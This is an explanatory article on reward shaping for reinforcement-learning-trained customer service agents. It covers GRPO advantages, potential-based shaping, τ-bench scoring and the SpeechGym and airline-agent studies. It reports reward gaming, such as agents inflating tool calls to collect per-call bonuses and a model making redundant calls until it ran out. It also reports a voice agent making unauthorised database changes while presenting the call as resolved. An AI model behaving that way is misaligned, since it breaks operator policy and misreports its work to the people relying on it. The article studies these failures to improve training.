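# Reward shaping for reliable conversational agents: training language models with intermediate and graded rewards

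## How a conversational agent is trained by reward, and what reward shaping adds

A conversational agent is software that talks with a person and acts on that person's behalf, for instance by looking up a booking or issuing a refund. A language model produces the agent's words and its *tool calls*, which are short structured commands that other software carries out. Developers often train these agents by reinforcement learning. The model holds many practice conversations, a program or a second model gives each one a score, called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reward shaping means deliberately changing or adding to the task's own reward to guide learning, for example by rewarding a correct intermediate step, giving partial credit for a half-finished job, or adding a bonus for a pleasant manner.

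Developers shape rewards because giving one point for success and nothing for failure can leave a weak model with nothing to learn from. But the model may learn to collect the extra rewards without doing the job any better, which is known as reward gaming.

### From pretrained model to agent

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a large body of text. A pretrained model can continue almost any document, including a transcript of a customer service call, but it does not reliably follow a particular airline's rules or write tool calls that a database will accept. Everything developers do to the model after pretraining is called post-training.

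Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect example conversations, written by people or by a stronger model, and train the model to reproduce the agent's side token by token. The model learns the format well, such as how to write a tool call and when to stop and wait for the customer. It learns less about recovering from mistakes, because the examples contain few of the mistakes that this particular model will make. Some projects skip this step. Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, trained two agents for airline customer service. The smaller went straight from its base checkpoint to reinforcement learning, while the larger started from a checkpoint already fine-tuned on another model's reasoning.

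In the reinforcement learning stage, the model practises on tasks. The rest of this section uses one example task from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025), a widely used test of customer service agents. A customer has a basic economy ticket and wants a different flight. The airline's written policy forbids changes to basic economy tickets and allows cancellation only within 24 hours of booking. The agent finds in the database that the customer booked 21 hours ago. It explains that it cannot change the ticket but can still cancel it and book a new one. The customer decides just to cancel, so the agent calls the cancellation tool, and the database lists the booking as cancelled.

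An airline could not supply enough patient customers for this kind of practice, so a second language model, called the user simulator, plays the customer. It receives a short written brief describing who the customer is, what they want, and what they will settle for. The agent never sees this brief, and the simulator answers the agent's messages in character. One complete practice conversation, including all its tool calls, is a rollout, and each message or tool call by the agent within it is a turn.

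During training, the algorithm picks a task and gives the model several attempts, or rollouts, each with a fresh copy of the database. The rollouts differ because the model and the simulator both sample their words with some randomness. The algorithm scores and compares the rollouts, adjusts the model's weights to make the better ones more probable, and moves on to new tasks. Modecrua and colleagues used batches of eight with four rollouts per task, capped each conversation at 40 turns, and had the model DeepSeek-V3 play the customer. On one flight cancellation task that they chose as an illustration, most of the change was in basic competence. Before training, the agent took 56 turns and tried to cancel the wrong reservation; afterwards, it took 28 turns and made both required tool calls correctly.

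### Where the reward can fall

Suppose the cancellation task requires the agent to cancel the right booking and tell the customer the correct refund. In one rollout, the agent cancels the right booking but then states the wrong refund. The table shows how that conversation would score under three kinds of reward. The amounts are invented for the example.

| Agent's turn | Sparse outcome reward | Graded outcome reward | Per-turn reward |
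|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the booking from the database | | | 0.2 |
| Explains the fare rule and asks for confirmation | | | 0.2 |
| Cancels the booking | | | 1.0 |
| States the wrong refund and closes | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

A sparse outcome reward is a single score of 0 or 1 at the end of the conversation, so this rollout earns 0, the same as one in which the agent did nothing useful. A graded outcome reward is also a single score at the end, but it gives partial credit. Per-turn rewards score each turn separately. They address credit assignment, the problem of deciding which turns deserve credit or blame for how a conversation came out. A single score at the end doesn't identify those turns. With per-turn rewards, the developer supplies that information by hand and can get it wrong.

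For tasks that end in a change to a database, developers can produce these scores with a final-state check, a program that compares the database at the end of the conversation with the correct one. The check takes little compute, and a fluent excuse from the agent can't change its result, but it doesn't measure whether the agent was polite or asked permission before cancelling. To score such behavior, developers use a model judge, a language model that reads the transcript and grades it against written criteria. A judge can assess far more than a final-state check, but it makes grading mistakes.

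### How GRPO turns scores into updates

The usual algorithm for the comparison step is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems. Older methods train a second network to estimate how well a rollout ought to go. GRPO does without it and compares each rollout with its siblings, the other attempts at the same task. If rollout $i$ earns total reward $R_i$, its advantage is

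$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{s_R}$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the group average and $s_R$ the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A positive advantage makes the tokens of that rollout more probable and a negative one makes them less probable.

If one of four rollouts of the cancellation task succeeds under a sparse outcome reward, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the group average is 0.25. The squared distances from that average are 0.5625 for the success and 0.0625 for each failure, which add up to 0.75. Dividing by four gives 0.1875, and the square root of that is the standard deviation, 0.433. The successful rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Some implementations divide by three instead of four, which gives advantages of 1.5 and −0.5. If two rollouts had succeeded, dividing by four would give each success an advantage of +1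 and each failure −1.

Two safeguards limit how far one such comparison can move the model. The first caps the ratio between each token's current probability and its probability when the model generated the rollout. Once that ratio leaves a narrow band around 1, moving it further no longer improves the objective. The second penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. In the gradient that *DeepSeekMath* derives, this penalty adds a small term to the advantage, which pushes a token's probability back up if the trained model has come to give it a lower probability than the reference does.

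The number of rollouts matters a good deal because GRPO scores each rollout only relative to its group. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that practitioners often use far more samples per prompt with GRPO than with older methods for this reason. It also notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives larger advantages to groups whose results are nearly unanimous. One success among eight rollouts gets an advantage of 2.65, while each success in a group that splits four and four gets only 1.

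The same division also affects shaping. Multiplying every score in a group by ten, or adding ten to each, leaves the advantages unchanged. A group of four failures in which one earned half marks, with scores of 0.5, 0, 0 and 0, therefore produces the same advantages as a group with one outright success, with scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0. Scores of 0.01, 0, 0 and 0 would too, apart from the effect of the tiny constant that most implementations add to the denominator. A small bonus therefore has a small effect only in groups where a larger part of the reward also varies. If all the responses in a group otherwise fail, differences in the bonus alone determine the advantages.

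### Groups that teach nothing

When all the rollouts in a group earn the same score, every difference from the average is zero and so is the standard deviation, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Implementations by convention set the advantage to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) describes, and the group contributes no reward-driven update. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls the tasks behind such groups "zero-variance prompts". They take as much computing time as any others.

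If the model solves a task with probability $p$ and the group holds $G$ independent rollouts, all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. In *TEV*, a project on agents for long computing tasks, Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) report that 66% of groups fail entirely at $p = 0.05$ and $G = 8$, and 92% at $p = 0.01$. Groups in which every rollout succeeds are equally useless, so *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) gives the total probability of a wasted group as $p^G + (1-p)^G$. That formula gives the following shares of wasted groups.

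| Chance of success per rollout | 4 rollouts | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 92% | 85% |
| 5% | 81% | 66% | 44% |
| 25% | 32% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 13% | 0.8% | under 0.01% |
| 95% | 81% | 66% | 44% |

GRPO with a sparse reward thus learns quickly from tasks that the model solves about half the time and hardly at all from tasks at either end, and a weak agent at the start of training may sit almost entirely in the top rows. (How large the wasted share was in one real training run comes up in the next section.)

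Computing the advantage differently does not help when all scores in a group are equal. *Selective Rollout* (2026) examines several variants of GRPO, including one that drops the division by the standard deviation, and observes that any comparison within such a group gives zero. DAPO, another variant, discards these groups and replaces them with new tasks. This keeps each update full, but the discarded rollouts have already been generated. Selecting tasks better beforehand avoids some of that wasted computation. But *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* notes that no selection method can create a gradient on a task the model never solves.

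A shaped reward can distinguish between failed rollouts. If all eight rollouts in a group fail but one found the right booking, partial credit gives that one a higher reward, so the model can learn from the group. Hu and colleagues point out that partial credit also helps when one of the eight succeeds, because a sparse reward gives the seven failures the same negative advantage, whether the agent was one step from the end or never got started.

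### Return-to-go

Per-turn rewards need one more piece of arithmetic, because a turn should get credit for its consequences as well as for its own immediate score. Looking up the booking is worth something mainly because it makes a correct cancellation possible later. The discounted return-to-go from turn $t$ is the reward at that turn plus all later rewards, each shrunk by a factor $\gamma$ (the discount, a number between 0 and 1) for every turn of delay:

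$$g_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = r_t + \gamma\, g_{t+1}$$

The second form makes the return-to-go quick to compute by working backwards from the final turn. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the per-turn rewards in the table above (0.2, 0.2, 1.0, −0.5) give a return-to-go of −0.5 for the final turn, then 1.0 − 0.45 = 0.55 for the cancellation, about 0.70 for the explanation and 0.83 for the lookup. The penalty for the wrong refund figure shrinks with each step back from the final turn. Each turn's return-to-go excludes rewards from earlier turns, so an early mistake doesn't lower the return for good turns that follow, as it would with a whole-rollout score.

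The choice of $\gamma$ matters more as conversations get longer. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a single reward of 1 at the end of a twenty-turn conversation, the first turn's return-to-go is 0.135.

### Shaping with a guarantee

Extra rewards caused unintended behaviour long before anyone applied them to language models. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, cite a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for moving towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point, because it earned reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal and lost none on the rest. An airline agent given a flat bonus for every database lookup could similarly collect extra reward by looking up the same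 booking five times.

The standard remedy is a theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Call everything that determines what can happen next the state $s$ (for the airline agent, the database and the conversation so far), and call the agent's rule for choosing actions its policy. Now choose any function $\Phi(s)$ that gives each state a progress score, known as its potential. When an action takes the agent from state $s$ to state $s'$, add to the ordinary reward

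$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent receives the change in potential as extra reward, so it loses reward when it undoes progress. The theorem is that a policy is optimal with this extra reward if and only if it is optimal without it. This holds even if the potential is inaccurate. Müller and Kudenko (2026) rely on this in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, where they use a small, error-prone model to score progress. Bad scores should slow learning without changing the best policy.

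The reason shows up when one adds the payments over a whole episode. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, does it for an episode that passes through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$. The discounted sum of the additions is

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \big(\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots + \big(\gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \gamma^{N-1}\Phi(s_{N-1})\big)$$

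Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The sum telescopes, and what remains is

$$\gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The agent cannot influence $\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the episode began, but its actions affect $\Phi(s_N)$ by determining where the episode ends. The guarantee therefore requires the potential to be zero in whatever state an episode ends. Grześ gives an example that violates this condition. An agent can finish in one of two states, the first with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, finishing in the first yields $1000\gamma$ and finishing in the second yields $100 + 10\gamma$, so for any discount above about 0.1 the agent prefers the first, despite its original reward of 0. The condition also applies to time limits. If training cuts a conversation off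 at turn 40, the potential of the state at that turn must count as zero.

For the flight cancellation, let the potential be 0 at the start, 0.3 once the agent has read the booking, 0.6 once the customer has confirmed and 1 once the database lists the cancellation. With $\gamma = 1$, the agent collects shaping rewards of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, then loses 1.0 when the conversation closes and the potential drops to zero. An agent that reads the booking and gives up collects 0.3 and loses it when the conversation closes. Looking the booking up again earns nothing because the potential does not change.

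Klassen proves the theorem differently, by showing that shaping lowers the long-run value of every action available in a state by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so their ranking cannot change. This identity holds for any policy, so nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal under shaping. The identity also suggests that a good potential is an estimate of how much reward the best policy could still collect from the state.

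Researchers disagree somewhat about potentials that change during training. Müller and Kudenko keep improving theirs and cite earlier work according to which the guarantee still holds. In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose using a model's estimate of how much text remains as a potential. They advise freezing it first, arguing that the standard result no longer applies directly once the potential changes with the policy. The disagreement is smaller than it seems because the earlier work also attaches conditions to the guarantee, but freezing the potential is the simpler way to be sure the guarantee holds.

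### Why the guaranteed kind cancels out under GRPO

Applied to GRPO, the telescoping sum has an awkward consequence. GRPO in its basic form adds up all the reward in a rollout and compares totals within a group. All rollouts in a group share a starting state: the same customer, the same database, the same policy document. If the final potential is zero, shaping changes every total by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$. Zhang and colleagues derive this common offset for any set of rollouts that begin in one state. The group average shifts by the same amount, so the numerator becomes

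$$\big(R_i - \Phi(s_0)\big) - \big(\bar{R} - \Phi(s_0)\big) = R_i - \bar{R}$$

and the standard deviation does not change either. Every advantage is exactly what it was. In particular, a group in which every rollout failed still has zero advantage throughout, so the kind of shaping that is provably safe does nothing for the groups that needed it.

Comparing returns-to-go at individual turns does not easily make potential-based shaping useful in GRPO. The shaping terms telescope as before, so the return-to-go from turn $t$ changes from $g_t$ to $g_t - \Phi(s_t)$. The deduction depends on the state at the start of the turn, not on what the agent then does, so if four rollouts are in different states at turn 5, the one that has made the most progress gets the largest deduction. Potential-based shaping helps most in older algorithms such as Q-learning, which keep a running estimate of the value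 of each action in each state and update it after every step. In those algorithms, a reward halfway through an episode improves an estimate immediately, but GRPO keeps no such estimates.

Any bonus that changes how whole rollouts compare under GRPO therefore falls outside the theorem. This covers most of the shaping that developers apply to language models, such as part marks at the end of a conversation, points for tone, or a reward for declining to answer. Some developers give up the guarantee knowingly, as Hu and colleagues do by leaving the final potential in place. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also includes a converse: without further knowledge of the task, any other kind of added reward may lead to a worse policy. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) explains what this means for common bonuses given to simulated agents in grid worlds.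 A bonus that the agent can receive only once avoids the endless circling but can still change which course of action the agent prefers. A bonus given at every step can favour longer episodes.

Such rewards can still be appropriate. A developer who gives partial credit for a partly completed task may well think partial completion has value, in which case the new objective is the one they wanted. But no theorem guarantees the result, so developers have to measure whether a shaped reward made an agent more reliable.

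### What counts as reliable

A reliable agent, as the term is used here, succeeds at the same task repeatedly, obeys its operator's policy, and does not invent answers. The airline agent fails the first requirement if it handles the cancellation on Monday but gets the identical request wrong on Tuesday. It fails the second if it cancels a ticket 30 hours after booking because the customer was persuasive, and the third if it quotes a refund that it never looked up.

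*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines reliability differently. Drawing on aviation and nuclear engineering, it divides reliability into consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety, with a model judge assessing compliance. The paper deliberately keeps all of these separate from competence, so an agent that fails a task every time gets full marks for consistent outcomes. That is sensible for an engineer who wants to know how a component behaves, but less so for a customer, so the definition used here must include success.

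The usual measure of repeated success is pass^k (read "pass hat k"), which Yao and colleagues introduced with τ-bench. It is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ independent attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. To estimate it, run each task $n$ times and count the successes $c$. The estimate for that task is

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

the share of all possible selections of $k$ trials that contain only successes. With three successes in four trials and $k = 2$, there are six possible pairs of trials, three of them wholly successful, so the estimate is 0.5. Squaring the success rate of 0.75 would have given 0.56, which is too high on average for samples this small. The better-known pass@k, common in tests of programming, is the chance that *at least one* of $k$ attempts succeeds. It rises with $k$ where pass^k falls, and for the same three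 successes in four it is 1. A programmer with automatic tests can throw away the bad attempts, but an airline that has cancelled the wrong ticket cannot.

The measure distinguishes between agents with the same average success rate. If one agent always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the others, while another has a 50% chance of solving each task, both have a pass^1 of 50%. At $k = 4$, the first still scores 50%, but the second scores 6%. Real agents fall between these extremes. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, solved about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single attempt and about 25% on eight out of eight attempts. If it had a 61% chance of solving every task, it would have solved only 2% of them all eight times, so many of its failures must have been concentrated on particular tasks.

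### What τ-bench and τ²-bench ask of an agent

τ-bench has two parts: 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. In each, the agent has a policy document, a set of tools (thirteen for the airline, six of which can change the database) and a customer played by a language model. The customer's brief is precise enough that only one final state of the database is correct under the policy, and Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times to hunt for ambiguities. Some rules are built into the tools, which refuse a payment method that does not belong to the customer. Others, such as baggage allowances by membership tier, exist only in the document, and the agent has to apply them itself.

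Scoring is all or nothing. The final database must match the correct one exactly, and the agent's messages must contain any information that the task requires. In one retail task, the customer would like to return a water bottle and also exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions, but the agent can do only one of these. The customer prefers whichever saves more money but wants to hear both figures. The agent succeeds if the return of the bottle is the only change to the database and its replies include the numbers 54.04 and 41.64. This is a sparse outcome reward as defined above, so developers can train on such tasks as well as test on them. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may still earn the reward after breaking the policy, for example by processing the return without first asking the customer to confirm.

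In τ-bench, only the agent can use tools. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom part in which the customer has tools too. For example, if the customer's phone has no data connection, the agent cannot fix the phone directly. It has to ask the customer to check the status bar, switch off airplane mode and report back, while it handles the account on the company's side. A program combines small standard faults into 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114. Success was around 20 percentage points lower when the agent had to work through the customer than when it controlled every tool itself. Tying the simulated customer to a simulated phone also made the customer more reliable, though it still made some errors.

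τ²-bench widens the ways of scoring as well. Besides the database and the required information, a task can call for a particular condition at the end (the phone has service), for particular tool calls somewhere in the conversation, or for a statement about the conversation that a model judge has to confirm, such as that the agent diagnosed the cause of the fault. The telecom tasks use only the first of these additions. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the benchmark to Southeast Asian languages, uses GPT-4.1 as the judge. It also takes its retail and airline tasks from a later, corrected release, and mentions a further version, τ³-bench, with a banking part and spoken conversations. A success rate "on τ-bench" can therefore refer to any of several sets of tasks, and two such figures are comparable only if they come from the same one.

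## A voice agent that failed almost every task at first

An agent that rarely succeeds gives GRPO little to learn from, because GRPO makes no update when all the scores in a group are identical. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *SpeechGym* with a customer service agent that talks to customers aloud. The team, from Amazon AGI Foundations and the University of Illinois, trained Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B, an open model that takes in and produces both text and audio. A second copy of the model, which is not trained, plays the caller.

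The tasks, tools and scoring come from τ²-bench, and the team added banking tasks that require the agent to get long numbers right. The agent converses in audio but writes its tool calls and reads their results as text, so a wrong order number in a call means the agent either misheard it or reasoned badly. At each step the agent calls a tool or speaks, and a conversation that uses up its 50 steps counts as a failure. Training adjusts a small set of weights added to the part of the model that reasons and doesn't change the part that produces the voice.

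### How one misheard character uses up a conversation

The team ran the same tasks by speech and by text and annotated the failures. The table shows the share of rollouts with each failure before training.

| Failure | Speech | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Misheard value (a name, an ID, a digit) | 32% | 2% |
| Tool error | 42% | 26% |
| Dead loop (repeating a call that has failed) | 29% | 18% |

One of these failures often leads to another. For example, a caller reads out an order number, and the agent mishears one character. It picks the right tool but enters the wrong number, and the tool returns an error because the database has no such order. The agent then repeats the same call and gets the same error until it runs out of steps, so it scores 0.

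Fan and colleagues conclude that speech introduces failures of perception rather than reasoning. But with text input, the same model still made tool errors in 26% of rollouts and fell into dead loops in 18%, repeating a failing call word for word. Mishearing was therefore not its only problem. Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Voice*, found a similar mixture of perception and reasoning failures in commercial voice agents. They examined 43 failed conversations on tasks that text models could solve but most voice agents could not, even with clean audio. The first critical error was a logic error by the agent in 13 conversations and a transcription error in 10. Still, the agents most often got stuck while checking the caller's identity, where they misrecorded names and email addresses even when the caller spelled them out.

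The *SpeechGym* agent also made unauthorized changes to the database. When a caller insisted on something the policy forbids, the agent would give in, make the change and end the call as if it had helped. The team suspects that an emotional voice puts more pressure on the agent than a transcript does, but they have no comparable figure for text.

### The reward

At the end of each conversation, the agent receives τ²-bench's own score. Each check $r_c$, such as whether the database matches the correct one, gives 0 or 1, and the outcome is their product over the set $\mathcal{B}$ of checks that the task uses:

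$$R = \prod_{c \in \mathcal{B}} r_c$$

The team added per-turn rewards to this sparse outcome reward, giving 0.1 for each successful tool call and −0.1 for each failed one. They assigned the outcome reward $R$ to the last step and computed each turn's return-to-go with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$.

Fan and colleagues illustrate the effect with four rollouts of one task, all of which fail. With the outcome reward alone, each scores 0. With the per-turn rewards, they might score 0.30, −0.10, 0.20 and 0.10. The group average is then 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.148, which gives advantages of about 1.18, −1.52, 0.51 and −0.17. The update favours the rollout with the most successful calls and discourages the fourth rollout, whose score is positive but below the group average.

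That example condenses each rollout into one number, but the training standardizes each turn's return separately. Suppose the agent mishears an order number and its call fails, then it asks again and makes two successful calls, but the task still fails. The returns for the three calls are 0.097, 0.199 and 0.1. Even the failed call has a slightly positive return, because the agent recovered from it. If the agent instead repeats the failing call ten times, the first of those calls has a return of −0.96. The outcome reward alone would give both rollouts 0.

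With the outcome reward alone, only 16% of groups carried a learning signal. An agent with about a 4% chance of success on every task would produce that figure with four rollouts per group. With the per-turn rewards, the share rose to 99.6%. The 16% and 99.6% figures come from separate training runs on the same tasks.

The 99.6% shows only that the scores within a group differed, and those differences may not have been useful. When every rollout in a group fails the task, the update depends entirely on the balance of successful and failed calls. If every rollout still failed in most groups of the shaped run, at least early on, then much of the training taught the agent to make calls that the database accepts. That is worth teaching an agent that mishears order numbers, but the agent can learn it without learning to complete the task.

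### The test on a separately built voice benchmark

The team then tested the trained agent, without further tuning, on τ-Voice, a spoken version of the airline, retail and telecom tasks in τ²-bench. A text model plays the caller, and its words pass through a speech synthesizer and a simulated telephone line, so the voices, sound quality and caller behaviour all differ from those in training.

| Measure on τ-Voice | Before training | After training |
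|---|---|---|
| Success, airline | 24% | 62% |
| Success, retail | 45% | 73% |
| Success, telecom | 4% | 24% |
| Success, average of the three | 24% | 53% |
| Tasks with unauthorised changes | 23% | 10% |
| Tasks with dead loops | 14% | 5% |
| Recovery after mishearing | 42% | 62% |
| Agent turns per task | 26 | 24 |
| Tokens per task | 51,195 | 48,398 |

The improvement is too large to be chance variation between tasks, as the 95% confidence intervals before and after training don't overlap in any of the three domains. On the tasks that it newly solved, the trained agent also used fewer turns than the untrained model (17.5 versus 23.4), so longer conversations don't explain the improvement. However, the agent attempted each task only once, so the results don't show how often it would succeed at the same task several times in a row.

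The untrained model's 24% success rate is hard to reconcile with its failing almost every task in training. If it had a 24% chance on every task, about two thirds of the groups of four would have contained both successes and failures, but only 16% did. Perhaps its successes were concentrated on a few tasks. The training environment may also have been harder, for instance if a 30-billion-parameter model played the caller less competently than GPT-4.1, which Ray and colleagues use. The team does not publish success rates in its own environment, so it isn't possible to tell.

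Fan and colleagues also report that the agent learned to ask callers to spell their names, although the reward includes nothing about spelling. The agent may simply have become better at following τ-Voice's standard instructions, which require every agent to ask for names letter by letter and to ask again if the identity check fails.

The trained agent ranked second on the benchmark's leaderboard, behind xAI's Grok. A reader might be wary of this rank, and there are concrete reasons to be.

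Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, reports a score of 67% for Grok's April 2026 model in its announcement, *𝜏-voice*. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, measured the same model at 52.1%, according to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*. Scores also depend on audio conditions. The OpenAI agent that Ray and colleagues tested fell from 49% with clean audio to 35% with noise, accents and interruptions, and the *SpeechGym* team does not state which condition it used. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* has since moved to a new version, τ-Voice 2.0. These differences don't affect the comparison before and after training, because both models were tested with the same pipeline.

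### How much of the gain comes from shaping

The paper doesn't report a final score for an agent trained in the same way on the outcome reward alone, so we can't tell how much of the rise from 24% to 53% is due to the per-turn rewards rather than the rest of the training. The team did collect training rollouts under the outcome reward alone, which is where the 16% comes from, and they write that such training "still trains".

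An older paper by Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025), *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Interactive Multimodal Tool-Use Agents*, comes closest to the missing comparison. They trained a smaller speech model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, on retail tasks and tested it on τ-bench with a customer who spoke aloud. The untrained model solved 14.8% of the tasks. Training with GRPO and the outcome reward, plus some mathematics problems to keep the model exploring, raised this to 34.8%. Adding a model judge's score for each turn raised it to 37.4%, which is only three more of the 115 tasks, compared with the 23 gained from training without the judge. The judge's scores improved consistency slightly more, raising the share of tasks solved in all four attempts from 16.5% to 20.9%.

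This leaves the question open for *SpeechGym*. Tan and colleagues first trained their model for 30 steps on easier tasks, which raised it above the near-total failure where shaping ought to help most. They also removed the identity check from the spoken test because their speech synthesizer garbled user IDs, and that check is where voice agents tend to get stuck. Shaping could well matter more without the easier training and with the identity check in place. But their result shows that an outcome reward can account for most of a gain of this size.

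The agent may also have practised on the tasks it was tested on, since Fan and colleagues report no division into training and test tasks. τ-Voice uses the same tasks as τ²-bench, its text version, and Sierra describes the tasks, tools and evaluator as "byte-for-byte identical". Fan and colleagues reply that a task is a scenario in which the caller improvises, so the agent has no transcript to replay. That is true, but each task still has a fixed customer, a fixed order and one correct final database. An agent that has encountered a customer many times in training may recognise the surname more easily over a bad line.

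Training can improve an agent on the tasks it practises while barely helping it on others. In *Screenshots or Tools?* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026), a different team led by Siqi Fan trained an agent to operate desktop software. Its success rate rose from 55.8% to 72.9% on the 74 training tasks but hardly changed on 235 other tasks. The τ-Voice result is good evidence that *SpeechGym*'s training carries over to new voices and a new caller, but it doesn't show whether the training carries over to new tasks.

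### Whether the bonus rewards needless calls

The 0.1 reward for each successful call isn't potential-based, as Fan and colleagues acknowledge, so the agent keeps it even when the call doesn't help complete the task. The final check still comes from τ²-bench, but the agent learns to maximize a total that also includes these call rewards.

Ten extra successful calls add about as much reward as solving the task. An agent that solves a task with five successful calls receives at most 1.5, while one that spends all 50 steps looking up the same booking fails the task but has a return of 3.95 at its first step. An unauthorised change also earns 0.1 if the tool accepts it, and if the conversation is going to fail anyway, the change can't lower the outcome score any further.

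There is little sign that the trained agent exploited this. Unauthorised changes became rarer, and tokens per task fell by 5%, when many extra lookups should have raised them. The agent could still have made a few extra lookups per task without being noticed. Tool calls in *SpeechGym* don't use up a conversational turn, so the turn count may not include them, and the team doesn't report how many calls the agent made before and after training.

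Other agents have also learned to make unnecessary tool calls. In *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), a model answering chemistry questions was trained with a reward for making the required tool calls and no penalty for extra ones. It ended up making 18.33 calls per question when only 3.15 were needed. About half were repeats, and in 97% of attempts the model ran out of calls before giving an answer. Its incentive to make extra calls was weaker than *SpeechGym*'s in one respect, because they earned no reward, but the reward also did not depend on the final answer. Once the reward also counted the share of calls that were necessary, the model made about three calls per question and always finished.

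Developers have found other ways to close the loophole. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) scores each tool call 0, or −1 if it fits a pattern such as consecutive repetition, so an agent can't gain reward by adding calls. Siqi Fan and colleagues give their bonus only once for each combination of tool and arguments, and never for calls that only read. Their agent used tools in 33% of spreadsheet attempts, up from 3%, but it solved no more of the held-out tasks. Nearly all its calls ran without error, but none of 23 pattern-based find-and-replace calls did what the task needed. The software reported success even when it had replaced nothing.

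*SpeechGym*'s database is stricter because a misheard order number produces an error, but an agent that cancelled the wrong one of a caller's two bookings would still earn the 0.1. Modecrua and colleagues, whose work *SpeechGym* cites as a precedent for its shaping, found that simple per-turn rewards could lower an airline agent's success rate by up to 14 percentage points.

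## An airline service agent: per-turn rewards that lowered success

The 14-point fall is the gap between two versions of Modecrua and colleagues' larger airline agent. The version trained on what the team calls a sparse outcome reward solved 68% of the test tasks. The version that also received per-turn rewards solved 54%, fewer than the 58% the model solved before any training.

The two agents are Qwen3.5-4B, with 4 billion parameters, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 30.5 billion, of which about 3 billion are active at a time. The team trained both on the airline tasks of the original τ-bench, then tested them on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench, with four attempts at each task and GPT-4.1 playing the customer.

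### The first reward scale

Every τ-bench task has an answer key that lists the tool calls a correct agent would make and their arguments (the details in each call, such as the booking number). Modecrua and colleagues compared each of the agent's turns with the key and scored it on this scale.

| What the agent did in the turn | Reward |
|---|---|
| Made a call that matches the key exactly | 1.0 |
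| Made a call that matches the key partly | 0.5 to 0.99 |
| Looked something up | 0.3 |
| Made some other change to the database | 0.1 |
| Only sent a message | 0 |
| Made a call that returned an error | −0.1 |
| Repeated an earlier call | −0.2 |

The agent earns credit for a partial match when it picks the right tool and gets at least one argument right. The reward is 0.5 plus half the share of arguments that are correct. A rebooking with three of its four arguments right earns 0.875, even though the incorrect argument would leave the wrong booking in the database and fail the task. The agent also earns 0.1 for a cancellation that the airline's policy forbids, but nothing for a message that correctly refuses it.

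With these rewards, the small model's success rate fell from 63.8% to 57.3%, and the large model's from 58% to 54%.

### Why a useful lookup can get a negative advantage

To turn the rewards into updates, the team used a variant of GRPO called MT-GRPO (multi-turn GRPO), which Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, had introduced for search agents. In the airline version, turn $k$ of rollout $i$, which has $K$ turns, gets the advantage

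$$A_{i,k} = \sum_{l=k}^{K-1} A^I_{i,l} + A^O_i$$

The last term, $A^O_i$, is the ordinary GRPO advantage for the outcome of the conversation and is the same for every turn. Each $A^I_{i,l}$ compares the reward at turn $l$ with the rewards that the other rollouts in the group earned at turn $l$. A turn's credit therefore depends on how its own reward and the rewards of all later turns compare with those of the other rollouts, and on the outcome.

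Per-turn rewards raised accuracy in Wei and colleagues' own experiment, in which a model searched Wikipedia in its first turn and answered a trivia question in its second. Trained with MT-GRPO, the model answered 50% of the validation questions correctly, compared with 33% when the researchers merged the same rewards into one score per rollout. With a sparse outcome reward, it stopped making successful searches and answered none correctly. But most of the reward for searching depended on whether the results contained the answer, whereas the airline agent earned 0.3 for any lookup.

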